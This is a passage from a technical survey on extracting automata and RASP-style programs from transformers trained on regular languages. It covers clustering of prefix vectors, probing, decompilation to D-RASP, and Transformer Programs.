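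Beckmann and colleagues also argue that a low compression score does not necessarily mean the model fails to recognise that two routes reach the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the random-walk model, including the 94 that failed the compression test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's vectors at the end of both routes. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, although the intersection remained readable from both routes in 99.8% of cases.

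The failure therefore seems to arise mostly during the continuation. On long rides far from the destination, which are rare in training, the model's record of its position weakens and it starts to allow illegal turns. Adding the vector for the correct intersection after each move raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, so a weak position signal explains only part of the failure.

A poor model can also get a misleadingly high compression score, because it can give two routes the same wrong continuations. Early in one training run, compression was already 0.404 when only 1.8% of the model's rides stayed on real streets.

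Beckmann and colleagues' evidence shows that both vectors contain information about the right intersection, but not that the two routes are equivalent for the model. The vectors may still differ in other ways that affect what the model does later. If some continuation gets different answers after the two routes, the smallest machine for the learnt language must put the routes in different states, regardless of what can be read from the vectors.

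## Can clustering the vectors of prefixes recover the states?

Researchers could read the current intersection from a taxi model's vectors only after training a classifier on examples labelled with the correct intersection. Clustering needs no labels. It groups prefixes whose vectors lie close together, treats each group as a state, and counts which group each symbol leads to. In principle, this could find the states of an unknown machine and show where the transformer stores them.

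Clustering vectors to recover states is an approach that comes from work on recurrent networks. It assumes that prefixes that lead to the same state have nearby vectors, which the survey *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis. This assumption is less safe for a transformer, which has no one-step update from one prefix's vector to the next, so each step of the procedure needs more checking.

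### From vectors to a machine

1. **Sample prefixes.** Uniformly random strings are a poor choice when the language has a dead state. In (01)\*, only one string of each length avoids the dead state, so a random string of 20 symbols has on average fewer than two live prefixes out of 21. The sample should include valid strings and near misses, with some strings held back for the final test.
2. **Choose a layer and a position, and record the vectors.** The usual position is the last symbol of the prefix.
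3. **Cluster them.** The most common method, K-means, starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which works with recurrent networks, first rescales the coordinates so that a few large ones don't dominate the distances. It found no clear benefit in two other clustering algorithms, OPTICS and DBSCAN.
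4. **Count transitions.** For each cluster and each symbol a, take the sampled prefixes u in that cluster and see which clusters the prefixes ua fall into.
5. **Check that the transitions are deterministic.** If a symbol leads from one cluster to several others, the cluster probably mixes states. Merrill and Tsilivis settle such conflicts by majority vote in the K-means baseline they use for recurrent networks. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* tries to split the offending cluster instead, which is safer, since a vote of 55 to 45 hides a real conflict.
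6. **Merge clusters that no continuation separates.** Hopcroft's algorithm starts with one group per label. It splits a group whenever some symbol takes only part of it into another group, and stops when no split remains. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use it to reduce machines extracted from recurrent networks.
7. **Test the machine on unseen strings,** including longer ones, against the transformer's own answers.

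The number of clusters, K, doesn't matter much as long as it is large enough. Step 6 corrects for a state being split across several clusters, but it cannot separate two states that share a cluster. Merrill and Tsilivis used 20 clusters for the Tomita grammars, whose smallest DFAs have at most five states, and found that changing the number had little effect. With a large K, however, some clusters contain few prefixes, which makes their transition counts unreliable.

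Choosing the layer is harder. After training on membership, the last layer can merge half and dead without getting any label wrong, but this causes a conflict in step 5, because a 1 leads from the merged cluster sometimes to start and sometimes to dead. In a network that composes blocks of symbols, early layers represent the effect of the last few symbols, which isn't yet the state.

No rule identifies the right layer in advance. One can run the procedure on every layer and keep the layer with the fewest conflicts, as long as the final test uses strings that were not used to choose the layer. Concatenating the vectors of all layers avoids the choice, but it adds many coordinates unrelated to the state, and K-means includes them all when it computes distances.

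### When clusters track the last symbol

In (01)\*, the prefixes 0 and 00 both end in 0, but 0 leads to the state half and 00 leads to the state dead. The prefix 1 also leads to dead, although it ends in a different symbol. The last symbol's embedding goes directly into the residual stream at the position where the experimenter records the vector, so the last symbol is often the easiest thing for a clustering algorithm to find.

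Suppose K is 2 and the clusters are "ends in 0" and "ends in 1". Every 0 leads to the first cluster and every 1 to the second, so the transitions are deterministic. The mistake is visible only in the labels, because the second cluster contains both 01, which the network should accept, and 1, which it should reject. If most of the sampled prefixes are dead, a majority vote labels the whole cluster "reject", and the conflict appears only as a small error rate.

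Sampling only valid strings removes even this warning. Every valid prefix that ends in 0 leads to the half state, and every one that ends in 1 leads to the start state. The procedure then returns the target machine without its dead state, even if the vectors encode only the last symbol.

More clusters can solve the problem if the vectors record the state as well. Henry and colleagues note that their extracted Mealy machine may emit different vectors for different input symbols while it is in a single state. A network that has learnt (01)\* could therefore easily have five clusters:

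| Cluster | Prefixes | Label | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ε | accept | C | E |
| B | 01, 0101, … | accept | C | E |
| C | 0, 010, … | reject | D | B |
| D | 00, 10, 000, … | reject | D | E |
| E | 1, 11, 001, … | reject | D | E |

Hopcroft's algorithm starts with the groups {A, B} and {C, D, E}. Reading a 1 leads to an accepting cluster from C but not from D or E, so C becomes its own group. No further split is possible, and the three groups {A, B}, {C} and {D, E} are the states start, half and dead, respectively.

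Another remedy is to put a neutral separator after each symbol and record the vector there, so that the recorded position doesn't contain the symbol's own embedding. Yang and colleagues used separators for a similar reason when they tested length generalisation.

### Drift and split states

Vectors can also move as the string gets longer, although the state stays the same. Take an attention head that averages over all positions, and let its value vectors be (0, 0) for the start marker, (1, 0) for the symbol 0 and (0, 1) for the symbol 1. Three prefixes that all end in 0 then have these averages:

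| Prefix | State | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | half | (0.500, 0.250) |
| (01)¹⁰0 | half | (0.500, 0.455) |
| (01)⁹000 | dead | (0.545, 0.409) |

The two prefixes in the state half are about three times as far apart as the two long prefixes, which are in different states, so k-means would tend to group these prefixes by length. Checking whether cluster membership depends on length would reveal this, and clustering each range of lengths separately might reduce it. Something similar can happen in recurrent networks. According to *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), Zeng and Smyth saw clusters become unstable on longer sequences, though their networks had only two hidden neurons.

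Even without drift, one state may have several clusters, because training does not directly reward merging them. Van Rossem and Saxe tracked a recurrent network as it learnt Parity from all strings of up to ten symbols. They counted two prefixes as the same state when their vectors nearly coincided. At first the number of states grew until almost every prefix had its own. Then states merged until they formed a finite machine, and the network began to handle much longer strings correctly. All 103,460 pairs of prefixes that merged were equivalent.

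But many equivalent pairs never merged, especially those involving short prefixes. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this with a model of gradient descent in which two vectors move closer together only if they are already close and the network has enough training data on what follows their prefixes. The final machine had many more than two states, and Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the usual two. Counting clusters before that step would have misrepresented what the network had learnt.

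### Are the states there to be found?

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a known quantity, such as the DFA's state, from a network's vectors. Recovering the states with a probe is easier than with clustering, because the probe is trained on the correct states. If a flexible probe fails, clustering the same vectors is unlikely to succeed.

Li and Cotterell probed transformers trained as language models on three languages. They joined the outputs of every attention and feed-forward sublayer at each position, then trained a linear classifier that first reduced this long vector to two dimensions so that they could plot it. The languages are built from the symbols a, b₀ and b₁, with variants:

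- **LDP-1** forbids b₀ before the first a and b₁ after it. The state is simply whether an a has occurred.
- **LDP-2** applies the same idea to two markers that must appear in order.
- **RDP-1** forbids b₀ before the *last* a and b₁ after it.

In RDP-1, a b₁ that follows an a is legal only if another a comes later, so it sends the machine back to its start state. The next a moves the machine forward again. Until a b₀ occurs, the machine's state must record whether a or b₁ came last, so this part of the machine is a memory cell.

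| Language | States, without the dead one | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy | Could the probe separate the states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDP-1 | 2 | 100.0% | 98.6% | yes |
| LDP-2 | 3 | 100.0% | 98.9% | yes |
| RDP-1 | 3 | 98.3% | 73.6% | no |

Accuracy here is the share of predicted symbols that the target allows. The network can score 98.3% and still mix up states, because the symbol *a* is legal on both sides of RDP-1's cycle, so it can often predict a legal symbol without distinguishing the two sides. A non-linear probe also fell short of perfect accuracy on RDP-1. The machine's size is unlikely to have caused the failure, judging by the comparison with LDP-2, which has the same number of states.

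The two successes are weaker evidence than the failure. Li and Cotterell don't report probing an untrained network. Even random attention weights would shift the average when the first a appears, so a probe might separate the states of LDP-1 before any training. K-means also may not recover states that a probe can separate, because a probe can use a direction in which the vectors barely vary, while K-means would group them by whatever varies most.

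An untrained control can greatly change what we can conclude from a probe. In the Manhattan experiment, Vafa and colleagues could read the current intersection from the trained models with at least 0.91 accuracy, compared with 0.10 for an untrained transformer, so training clearly created most of what the probe read there.

### Clusters in a modified transformer

The clearest picture of clusters comes from RegularGPT, an architecture designed to produce them. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*, built it to compose transitions in pairs. With a chunk size of two, each attention layer combines only two positions, and the distance between them doubles from layer to layer. The layers share their weights, and their number grows with the logarithm of the string's length, so a longer string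 passes through the same layer more times.

This version was trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and was 100% accurate on strings of 41 to 500 symbols for both Parity and cycle navigation (a walk around a ring of five positions). An ordinary transformer scored close to chance on both. Chi and colleagues then collected the feed-forward outputs from all layers for a string of 500 symbols and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis. The plot showed two clusters for Parity and five for cycle navigation.

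These clusters correspond to transition functions, not states. Each vector represents what a block of symbols does to any starting state. In Parity, a block either keeps the state or flips it, and in cycle navigation it moves the walker by zero to four places. Both tasks happen to have as many functions as states. But (01)\* has three states and six functions, so a network of this kind could show six clusters. Applying each cluster's function to the start state would then give the corresponding state.

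Chi and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and did not use them to extract a machine. Weight sharing also makes the clusters tidier than we should expect in other transformers, because each layer's output must be in a form that the same weights can process next. Nothing requires an ordinary transformer to represent the same function in the same way at different depths.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

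In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) ran K-means on vectors from ordinary transformers, but the strings came from a hidden Markov source rather than a DFA. The source has four hidden states and six symbols. Its transition probabilities are the same in every experiment, but the symbols indicate the current state clearly in the easy case, moderately in the medium case and barely in the hard case.

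After the prefix 010, the DFA for (01)\* is certainly in half, but a prefix usually gives an observer of a hidden Markov source only a belief about its state. Even an ideal observer identifies the next symbol's hidden state correctly only 55.7% of the time in the easy case and 38.0% in the hard case. A perfect predictor's vectors should therefore reflect a range of beliefs, and may not form four neat clusters. Also, in a DFA the state and the next symbol together determine the next state, while X measures the probability of each move averaged over symbols.

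The transformers had two layers and vectors of 64 numbers, and were trained until their predictions were nearly as good as the ideal observer's. X clustered the vectors with K = 4, used known labels to match each cluster to a hidden state, and then kept the clusters and their matches fixed. X then counted moves between clusters on new strings and compared their frequencies with the source's true transition probabilities. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the four states, so zero is a perfect match.

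| Case | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy case, the clusters appeared to recover the states, but comparison with an untrained network gave no sign that training created this structure. In the medium case, training helped by 0.049 on average. In the hard case, the clusters were no better than shuffled or random labels, although the networks still predicted almost as well as possible. A second source with different transition probabilities showed the same decline from easy to hard.

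The last-symbol trap could explain the untrained network's result. In the easy case, the first hidden state mostly emits symbols one and two, the second emits three, the third emits four, and the fourth emits five and six. If we ignore the network and treat the last symbol's group as the state, the source's published probabilities imply a transition error of about 0.10 in the easy case and 0.19 in the medium case. Both figures are lower than the trained network's, so the network's transition errors are not evidence that the clusters contain anything beyond the last symbol.

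X included a control based on visible history, but it clustered prefixes by their last four symbols, weighted equally. Its errors were 1.032 in the easy case and 0.964 in the medium case, far worse than random labels. Clustering by the last symbol alone would have been a harder baseline to beat.

### Swapping and forcing states

Clusters might be a convenient summary of the vectors that the network doesn't use. X tested this by changing vectors and observing the network's next-symbol prediction.

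An activation swap replaces the vector in one string with a donor vector from another. If the clusters are meaningful, a donor from the same cluster should change the prediction little, and a donor from a different cluster should change it more. In the easy case, the average change was 0.009 for same-cluster donors and 0.236 for different-cluster donors. The averages were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium case, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard case.

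State forcing replaces the vector at position 12 with a cluster's average vector. The prediction should then resemble the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. The table shows the distance between the prediction and those probabilities, so lower figures are better.

| Case | No change | Correct cluster's average | Wrong cluster's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
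| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the hard case, the wrong average worked almost as well as the right one, so the improvement had little to do with the state. Forcing also has a weakness that swapping avoids, because an average of many vectors may not resemble any vector the network normally produces.

Both tests show that vectors in the same cluster lead to similar predictions. They can't show that the network uses the cluster to compute its next state, so calling them "causal" overstates what they establish. X recorded the vectors at what appears to be the output of the second and last layer. The network uses that vector only to predict the next symbol, so a swap there gives the recipient the donor's prediction.

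Testing that would require intervening earlier in the network and observing the effect. For (01)\*, one could take a dead prefix, replace a middle-layer vector at its last position with one from a prefix in the half state, add a 1, and see whether the network now accepts. Failure would still be hard to interpret, because the state might be spread over several positions, and the added 1 can also attend to those before the swapped one, which are unchanged.

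### Little direct evidence for transformers

Most research on clustering and state merging concerns recurrent networks. No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure on an ordinary transformer trained on a regular language, from sampling prefixes to testing the extracted machine on new strings.

State merging is a natural alternative to K-means because it doesn't need the number of states in advance. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) builds a tree from sampled strings, then merges states whose similarity score falls below a threshold. The same method could be used on transformers, since it needs only strings, vectors and outputs, but it would still have the last-symbol and drift problems. A tight threshold would leave equivalent prefixes in separate states, and a loose one could merge the half and dead states.

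Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging among the hidden vectors of a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. They found no clear merging during training, but the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, as the number of states had in the recurrent network. This only hints that merging might appear in a transformer's attention patterns, because modular subtraction on short fixed inputs does not involve tracking a state along a string.

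Some researchers have clustered the vectors of much larger models, where there are no known states to compare the clusters with. *LUNA* (2023) uses K-means, Gaussian mixtures and other methods to turn a language model's hidden vectors into a Markov chain for analysing the model's trustworthiness. In Llama-7b, the outputs of all 32 layers come to 131,072 numbers per token, so *LUNA* compresses them first. Such a chain can help spot unusual behaviour even if its states don't correspond to anything the model computes.

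*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* rewrites the attention of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent computation instead of clustering vectors. This computation keeps two running sums, the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average. The paper then approximates the resulting network with a weighted automaton, which assigns numbers to strings. The sums contain exactly the information required to compute the attention, but they are continuous, so this method does not by itself yield a small set of discrete states.

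## Can a trained transformer be rewritten as a short program?

A finite-state machine describes a transformer as moving from state to state, but most trained transformers don't compute that way. A program written in the language RASP can follow a transformer's structure more closely, because each RASP operation corresponds to something a layer does. Researchers can now translate an ordinary trained transformer into a dialect of RASP and, in some cases, shorten the resulting program until a person can read it.

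### The RASP language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program works on whole sequences, with one value per position, and has three main kinds of operation:

- **Element-wise** operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, like a transformer's feed-forward network.
- **Select** compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "same symbol".
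- **Aggregate** gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

This program, in simplified notation, computes the fraction of 1s so far:

```
is_one = 1 if symbol == "1" else 0
so_far = select(every position up to this one)
frac   = aggregate(so_far, is_one)
```

On the string 011, `is_one` is 0, 1, 1. Each position selects itself and every earlier position, so the averages are 0, 1/2 and 2/3.

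RASP has no loops that depend on the input, so a program also shows how many layers are enough for a task. The program for reversing a string needs two. Trained transformers with two layers averaged 99.9% accuracy on this task, and those with one layer averaged 23.1%. But training may not find the program a person would write. In one network trained to reverse strings, the second layer's attention matched the program, while the first layer seemed to compute the string's length differently.

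### From programs to weights

The first tools converted programs into transformers. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a RASP program into a transformer's weights. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, then builds attention heads and feed-forward layers to compute those variables. These transformers have no layer normalisation. Because their programs are known, researchers can use them to check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer.

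Tracr also made it possible to train decompilers, which translate weights back into programs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer to recover each program from its weights. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the outputs were identical to the original and 73% computed the same function. But they tested the decompiler only on compiled weights, which are mostly zeros. They point out that training produces dense, unstructured weights.

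### Turning paths into variables

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small GPT-2-style transformers, trained in the ordinary way, into a dialect called D-RASP ("decompiled RASP"). In D-RASP, select gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and aggregate turns the scores into weights with a softmax, as attention does.

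A transformer begins by adding a symbol's embedding to a position vector. D-RASP keeps the symbol and position in separate variables. The variable `token` has one entry per symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the current symbol and 0s elsewhere, and `pos` does the same for positions. The transformer's first vector is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are its embedding matrices.

An attention head's score for positions i and j multiplies two such sums, so it expands into four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each becomes a separate select operation. The symbol-with-symbol term is

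token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(j),

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per symbol, however wide the network is. A person can therefore read from it how strongly a 0 attends to a 1.

The head then takes a weighted average. Averaging vectors and then multiplying by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying first, so D-RASP can average `token` and `pos` directly and apply the matrices later. The averaged `token` is a histogram of the symbols the head attended to. A head in the next layer can average these histograms. Every path from the input through a series of heads gets its own variable, whose entries still stand for symbols or positions.

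Feed-forward networks are not linear, so this doesn't work for them. Each network's output becomes a new variable with as many entries as the transformer's vectors, and those entries have no obvious meaning.

Layer normalisation is another obstacle. It divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on all the paths at once, so the paths no longer contribute separately. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant multiplier γ′ can replace this division with almost no effect on the outputs:

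(x − x̄)γ / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β  →  (x − x̄)γ′ + β

The neighbouring weight matrices can then absorb the new expression.

Huang and colleagues prove that if the replacement is exact, some D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the transformer, and they show how to write it down from the weights. The proof goes layer by layer, showing that if the residual stream entering a layer is a linear combination of the program's variables, so is the stream leaving it.

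However, the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Suppose each layer has four heads, and the feed-forward network is split to handle each variable separately. The heads produce four new variables from every existing one, and the feed-forward network then doubles the total, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The program starts with two variables and has 20,000 after four layers. It also needs a select operation for every pair of variables in every head, or 16 million in the fourth layer alone. The complete program has 56 lines for one layer and 16,201,616 lines for four.

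### Cutting the program down

Most of these lines may have no effect on the answer. To find out which ones matter, Huang and colleagues intervene on the network. They put a gate on each connection, which either lets the value through or replaces it with a learned constant that carries no information about the input. Training adjusts the gates to minimise

D + λ · (expected number of open gates),

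where D measures how far the program's outputs are from the transformer's. A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program, so they try many values. The same training learns the constant multipliers for layer normalisation.

They avoid writing out all 16 million lines by first pruning connections between whole components, then the remaining paths, and finally individual select operations.

The next step is to make the surviving operations readable. Where possible, they split each feed-forward network into single-input functions and retrain these. They then try to replace each function with one from a library. One library function leaves its input unchanged, and another puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0s elsewhere. A similar library for select operations contains matrices for conditions such as "same symbol" and "previous position".

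If nothing in the library fits, a person has to inspect examples of the operation's inputs and outputs. This was common in the published programs, where library entries replaced only 34% of the select operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations.

Decompilation counts as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answers as the transformer at every position that counts in training. Requiring agreement at every position is strict, but a successful program can still differ from the transformer on up to one input in ten. Two of the published programs also fell below the threshold, to 80% and 86%, once library entries were in place.

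The largest reduction was on the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string. The one-layer network's program went from 56 lines to three, and the four-layer network's went from 16,201,616 lines to three. The three-line program averages `token` over the whole string, uses the histogram as the output scores, and picks the symbol with the highest score.

### Which languages could be decompiled

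Huang and colleagues also trained networks on 17 regular languages, using only valid strings of up to 50 symbols and next-symbol labels. For each language, they kept the network that did best on longer strings. In 14 languages, that network was right on at least 90% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols. Decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14 and for none of the other three.

| Language | What determines the label on valid strings | Generalised | Decompiled |
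|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, or 1\* | nothing, as the label never changes | yes | yes |
| Tomita 2, or (10)\* | the last symbol | yes | yes |
| aa\*bb\*cc\*dd\*ee\* | the last symbol | yes | yes |
| {a,b}\*d{b,c}\* | whether a d has occurred | yes | yes |
| Tomita 7, or 0\*1\*0\*1\* | which of the four runs has been reached | yes | yes |
| (aa)\* | whether the length is odd or even | yes | yes |
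| D₂, D₄, D₁₂ | the nesting depth | yes | yes |
| D₃ | the nesting depth | yes | no |
| (aaaa)\*, (abab)\* | the length modulo four | yes | no |
| Tomita 4 (no three 0s in a row) | the number of 0s at the end | yes | no |
| {0,1,2}\*02\* | whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0 | yes | no |
| Tomita 3, 5, 6 | counts or run lengths modulo two or three | no | no |

The first three successes are less impressive than the others because their programs use no attention. The program for 1\* always gives the same output. The program for (10)\* uses only the current symbol. After a 1, the next symbol must be 0, and after a 0, the string may end or continue with a 1. This is correct on every valid string, but the program also allows the string to end after the invalid string 00, as do clusters that record only the last symbol.

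The program for (aa)\* compares the current position with the position of the start marker, then uses an element-wise operation to determine whether the distance is odd or even. The Tomita 7 program uses attention twice to detect whether the string already contains a run of 1s, followed by a run of 0s and another run of 1s. If it does, another 0 is forbidden.

The five networks that generalised but could not be decompiled all failed when a constant multiplier replaced layer normalisation. After that replacement, no pruned version matched the original on 90% of strings. The D₁₂ network also fell slightly short at this step, but it passed the threshold after later pruning, so Huang and colleagues count it as a success.

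### Brackets nested up to four deep

The program for D₄ is short enough to work through by hand. In this language, a opens a bracket and b closes one. The network had one layer with two heads, and pruning removed everything except one average and one feed-forward operation:

```
hist   = aggregate(token) with equal weights
scores = element_wise_op(hist)
output = sigmoid(scores)
```

The published version has a fourth line, which passes the scores on unchanged. The program agreed with the network on 99% of test strings.

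The first line computes what fraction of the symbols so far are a, b and the start marker. No library function matched the element-wise operation, so Huang and colleagues worked out its behaviour from sample inputs:

- An a may follow if #a − #b < 4.
- A b may follow if #a > #b.
- The string may end if #a = #b.

These rules use counts, but the histogram contains only fractions. The start marker solves this problem. It occurs exactly once, so its fraction is the size of one symbol. Dividing the difference between the fractions of a and b by the marker's fraction gives #a − #b:

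| Prefix | Marker | a | b | #a − #b | a may follow | b may follow | May end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| aab | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | no | yes | no |
| ab | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| ba | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | yes | no | yes |

On valid prefixes, #a − #b is the nesting depth, which ranges from 0 to 4. We can turn the program into a DFA by making each depth a state. Reading a moves the DFA from depth d to d + 1, and reading b moves it to d − 1, wherever the program allows that symbol. Depths 1, 2 and 3 have the same label but are different states. The resulting five states are those of the smallest DFA for D₄, excluding its dead state.

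The last row of the table shows what goes wrong without the dead state. The string ba is invalid because it closes a bracket before opening one. But it has the same histogram as ab, and the program uses only the histogram, so it must give both strings the same label and allow ba to end.

The same is true of any string with equal numbers of a's and b's, because some valid string has the same histogram. If the three rules hold for every histogram, the "may end" labels accept exactly these strings. That language isn't regular, for the same reason that the language of brackets with unlimited nesting isn't. A program that behaves like a five-state machine on valid prefixes can therefore need infinitely many states when it reads arbitrary strings.

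Counts can replace states only where the order of the symbols doesn't matter. From depth 2, ab and ba both lead back to depth 2, but from depth 0, ab leads back to depth 0 and ba leads to the dead state. A histogram can't record that difference. Recognising the language would require a record of earlier errors, like the one in the C-RASP program for (01)\*. Keeping that record would take a second layer, which this network lacks. Weiss and colleagues include a similar check for earlier errors in their RASP program for a related bracket language.

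As with the corridor machine that stood in for (01)\*, the error matters only if someone uses the final label to decide whether a whole string is valid. The program never generates ba, because it forbids b as the first symbol.

We also can't be sure that the transformer makes the same error. Huang and colleagues measured match accuracy only on valid strings, so the 99% agreement doesn't cover ba. The transformer has position vectors and a second attention head, and pruning could have removed something that matters only on invalid strings. Running the transformer on ba would show whether it makes the error on that string.

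The networks for D₂ and D₁₂ use similar algorithms, but their attention gives unequal weights to a and b. Later operations have to correct for this, so the programs are longer.

### Is it the transformer's own algorithm?

A program can match a transformer's answers without using the same algorithm. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives a small example with two RASP programs that detect an a followed immediately by a b. One tests the pair jointly, while the other checks separately whether the previous symbol is a and whether the current symbol is b, then combines the results. The two transformers that Tracr compiled from these programs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 strings of up to four symbols.

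Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count. They then made 100 networks for each algorithm, all with at least 96% accuracy. They could distinguish the algorithms by comparing the networks' internal vectors, but not by comparing the networks' accuracy.

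Decompilation has an advantage over L\* here because it starts from the transformer's weights and tests the effect of removing parts. It can distinguish two algorithms in the same network at different times. Huang and colleagues trained a network to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. To predict the next symbol, the network has to find where the last two symbols occurred before. After 3,300 training steps, its program matched the two symbols separately and added the scores. By the end of training, the network's accuracy had hardly changed, but its program first used a feed-forward layer to combine three neighbouring symbols into one variable.

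But some parts of the final program are newly trained rather than taken from the original transformer. The researchers train the constants that replace pruned connections, and they retrain feed-forward networks when they split them. Both steps improve the match, so some of the program's accuracy could come from this training. The researchers also prune to find a set of operations that is sufficient to reproduce the answers, so if the transformer computes something in two ways, the program may include only one of them.

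The results are fairly stable. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on the most-frequent-symbol task from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks had the same final program.

### What does a failed decompilation mean?

Huang and colleagues argue that a failure to decompile a transformer is usually a scientific finding about the transformer. Theory links success on longer strings to short programs in C-RASP, the dialect based on counting, so a network that doesn't generalise probably has no short program to find.

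The results on algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying support this view. In the main comparison, exactly the networks that generalised could be decompiled, even among networks with similar architectures. Keeping the original layer normalisation usually didn't help much with the others, because they still needed many of their connections.

However, a network that doesn't generalise is unlikely to pass the test, because the program has to match the network on strings of up to 150 symbols, including long ones where the network's mistakes may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 symbols and poor on the longest strings. When the program had to match only up to 50 symbols, they could decompile three of the six. Their failure to decompile the other three is better evidence that those networks' computations are complicated.

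The link between generalising and being decompilable is also looser than the main comparison suggests. In the experiment with different random starting points, which covered eight algorithmic tasks, at least three networks were decompiled even though they didn't generalise, and at least three others generalised but were not decompiled. The first group contradicts a claim by Bakalova (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that networks that don't generalise cannot be decompiled.

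The five failures on regular languages are the hardest to attribute to the transformer. Theory predicts the failure on {0,1,2}\*02\*, which C-RASP cannot express. The other four languages have short programs if the program can use positions, as these networks can. D₃ is the clearest case, because D₂ and D₄ could both be decompiled, and the D₄ program would recognise the valid prefixes of D₃ if its threshold were three instead of four.

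The D₃ network may well use a similar algorithm that depends on layer normalisation. In a string of 150 symbols, one extra bracket changes the histogram by less than 0.01. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify such small differences, while a constant multiplier can't adjust to each string. A network that relied on this could have a simple algorithm that no short D-RASP program can express. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program when the assumption about layer normalisation fails. They consider this uncommon, but it could explain up to five of the 14 cases here.

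A successful decompilation is therefore much more informative than a failed one. It produces a specific program that anyone can test on new strings, whereas a failure shows only that this search found no short program with constant multipliers in place of layer normalisation.

Two experiments would help to separate the explanations. One is to repeat the regular-language experiments with different random starting points, which Huang and colleagues didn't do. If other D₃ networks could be decompiled, the failure would be peculiar to one network. The other is to try the pipeline on transformers compiled with Tracr, where a short program certainly exists. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes networks with mechanisms known by construction as the clearest standard for judging methods of this kind. The Tracr test would show how often pruning misses a program, but it couldn't test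 the assumption about layer normalisation, because Tracr's transformers have none.

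## Can a transformer be trained so that its computation can be read off?

Decompiling an ordinary transformer can fail because the network relies on something, such as layer normalisation, that no short program reproduces. An alternative is to train a transformer built only from parts that translate exactly into code. This makes extraction simple but training harder, and the resulting network differs in kind from the ordinary transformers in earlier sections.

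### Transformer Programs

Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen took this approach in *Learning Transformer Programs*. In an ordinary transformer, the components' outputs overlap in the residual stream. In a Transformer Program, each component writes to its own named variable. The first two variables are the symbol and its position, and three kinds of component add the rest:

- A categorical attention head compares a variable at the current position with a variable at other positions. Its rule pairs each value of the first with exactly one value of the second. The head copies a value from the nearest matching position, or from the start marker if nothing matches.
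- A numerical attention head counts the matching positions, or adds up numbers stored there.
- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table that takes two variables and returns a new one.

At the end, a linear classifier adds up what each variable contributes to each label's score and outputs the label with the highest score.

Two layers of these components are enough for (01)\*. Here is a hand-made program running on 0110:

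| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous symbol | marker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error here | no | no | yes | no |
| Error so far | no | no | yes | yes |
| State | half | start | dead | dead |

A first-layer head copies the previous symbol. A lookup table then outputs an error if two neighbouring symbols are the same or if the string starts with 1. A second-layer head looks for any error so far. If there is one, the state is dead. Otherwise, the last symbol determines the state.

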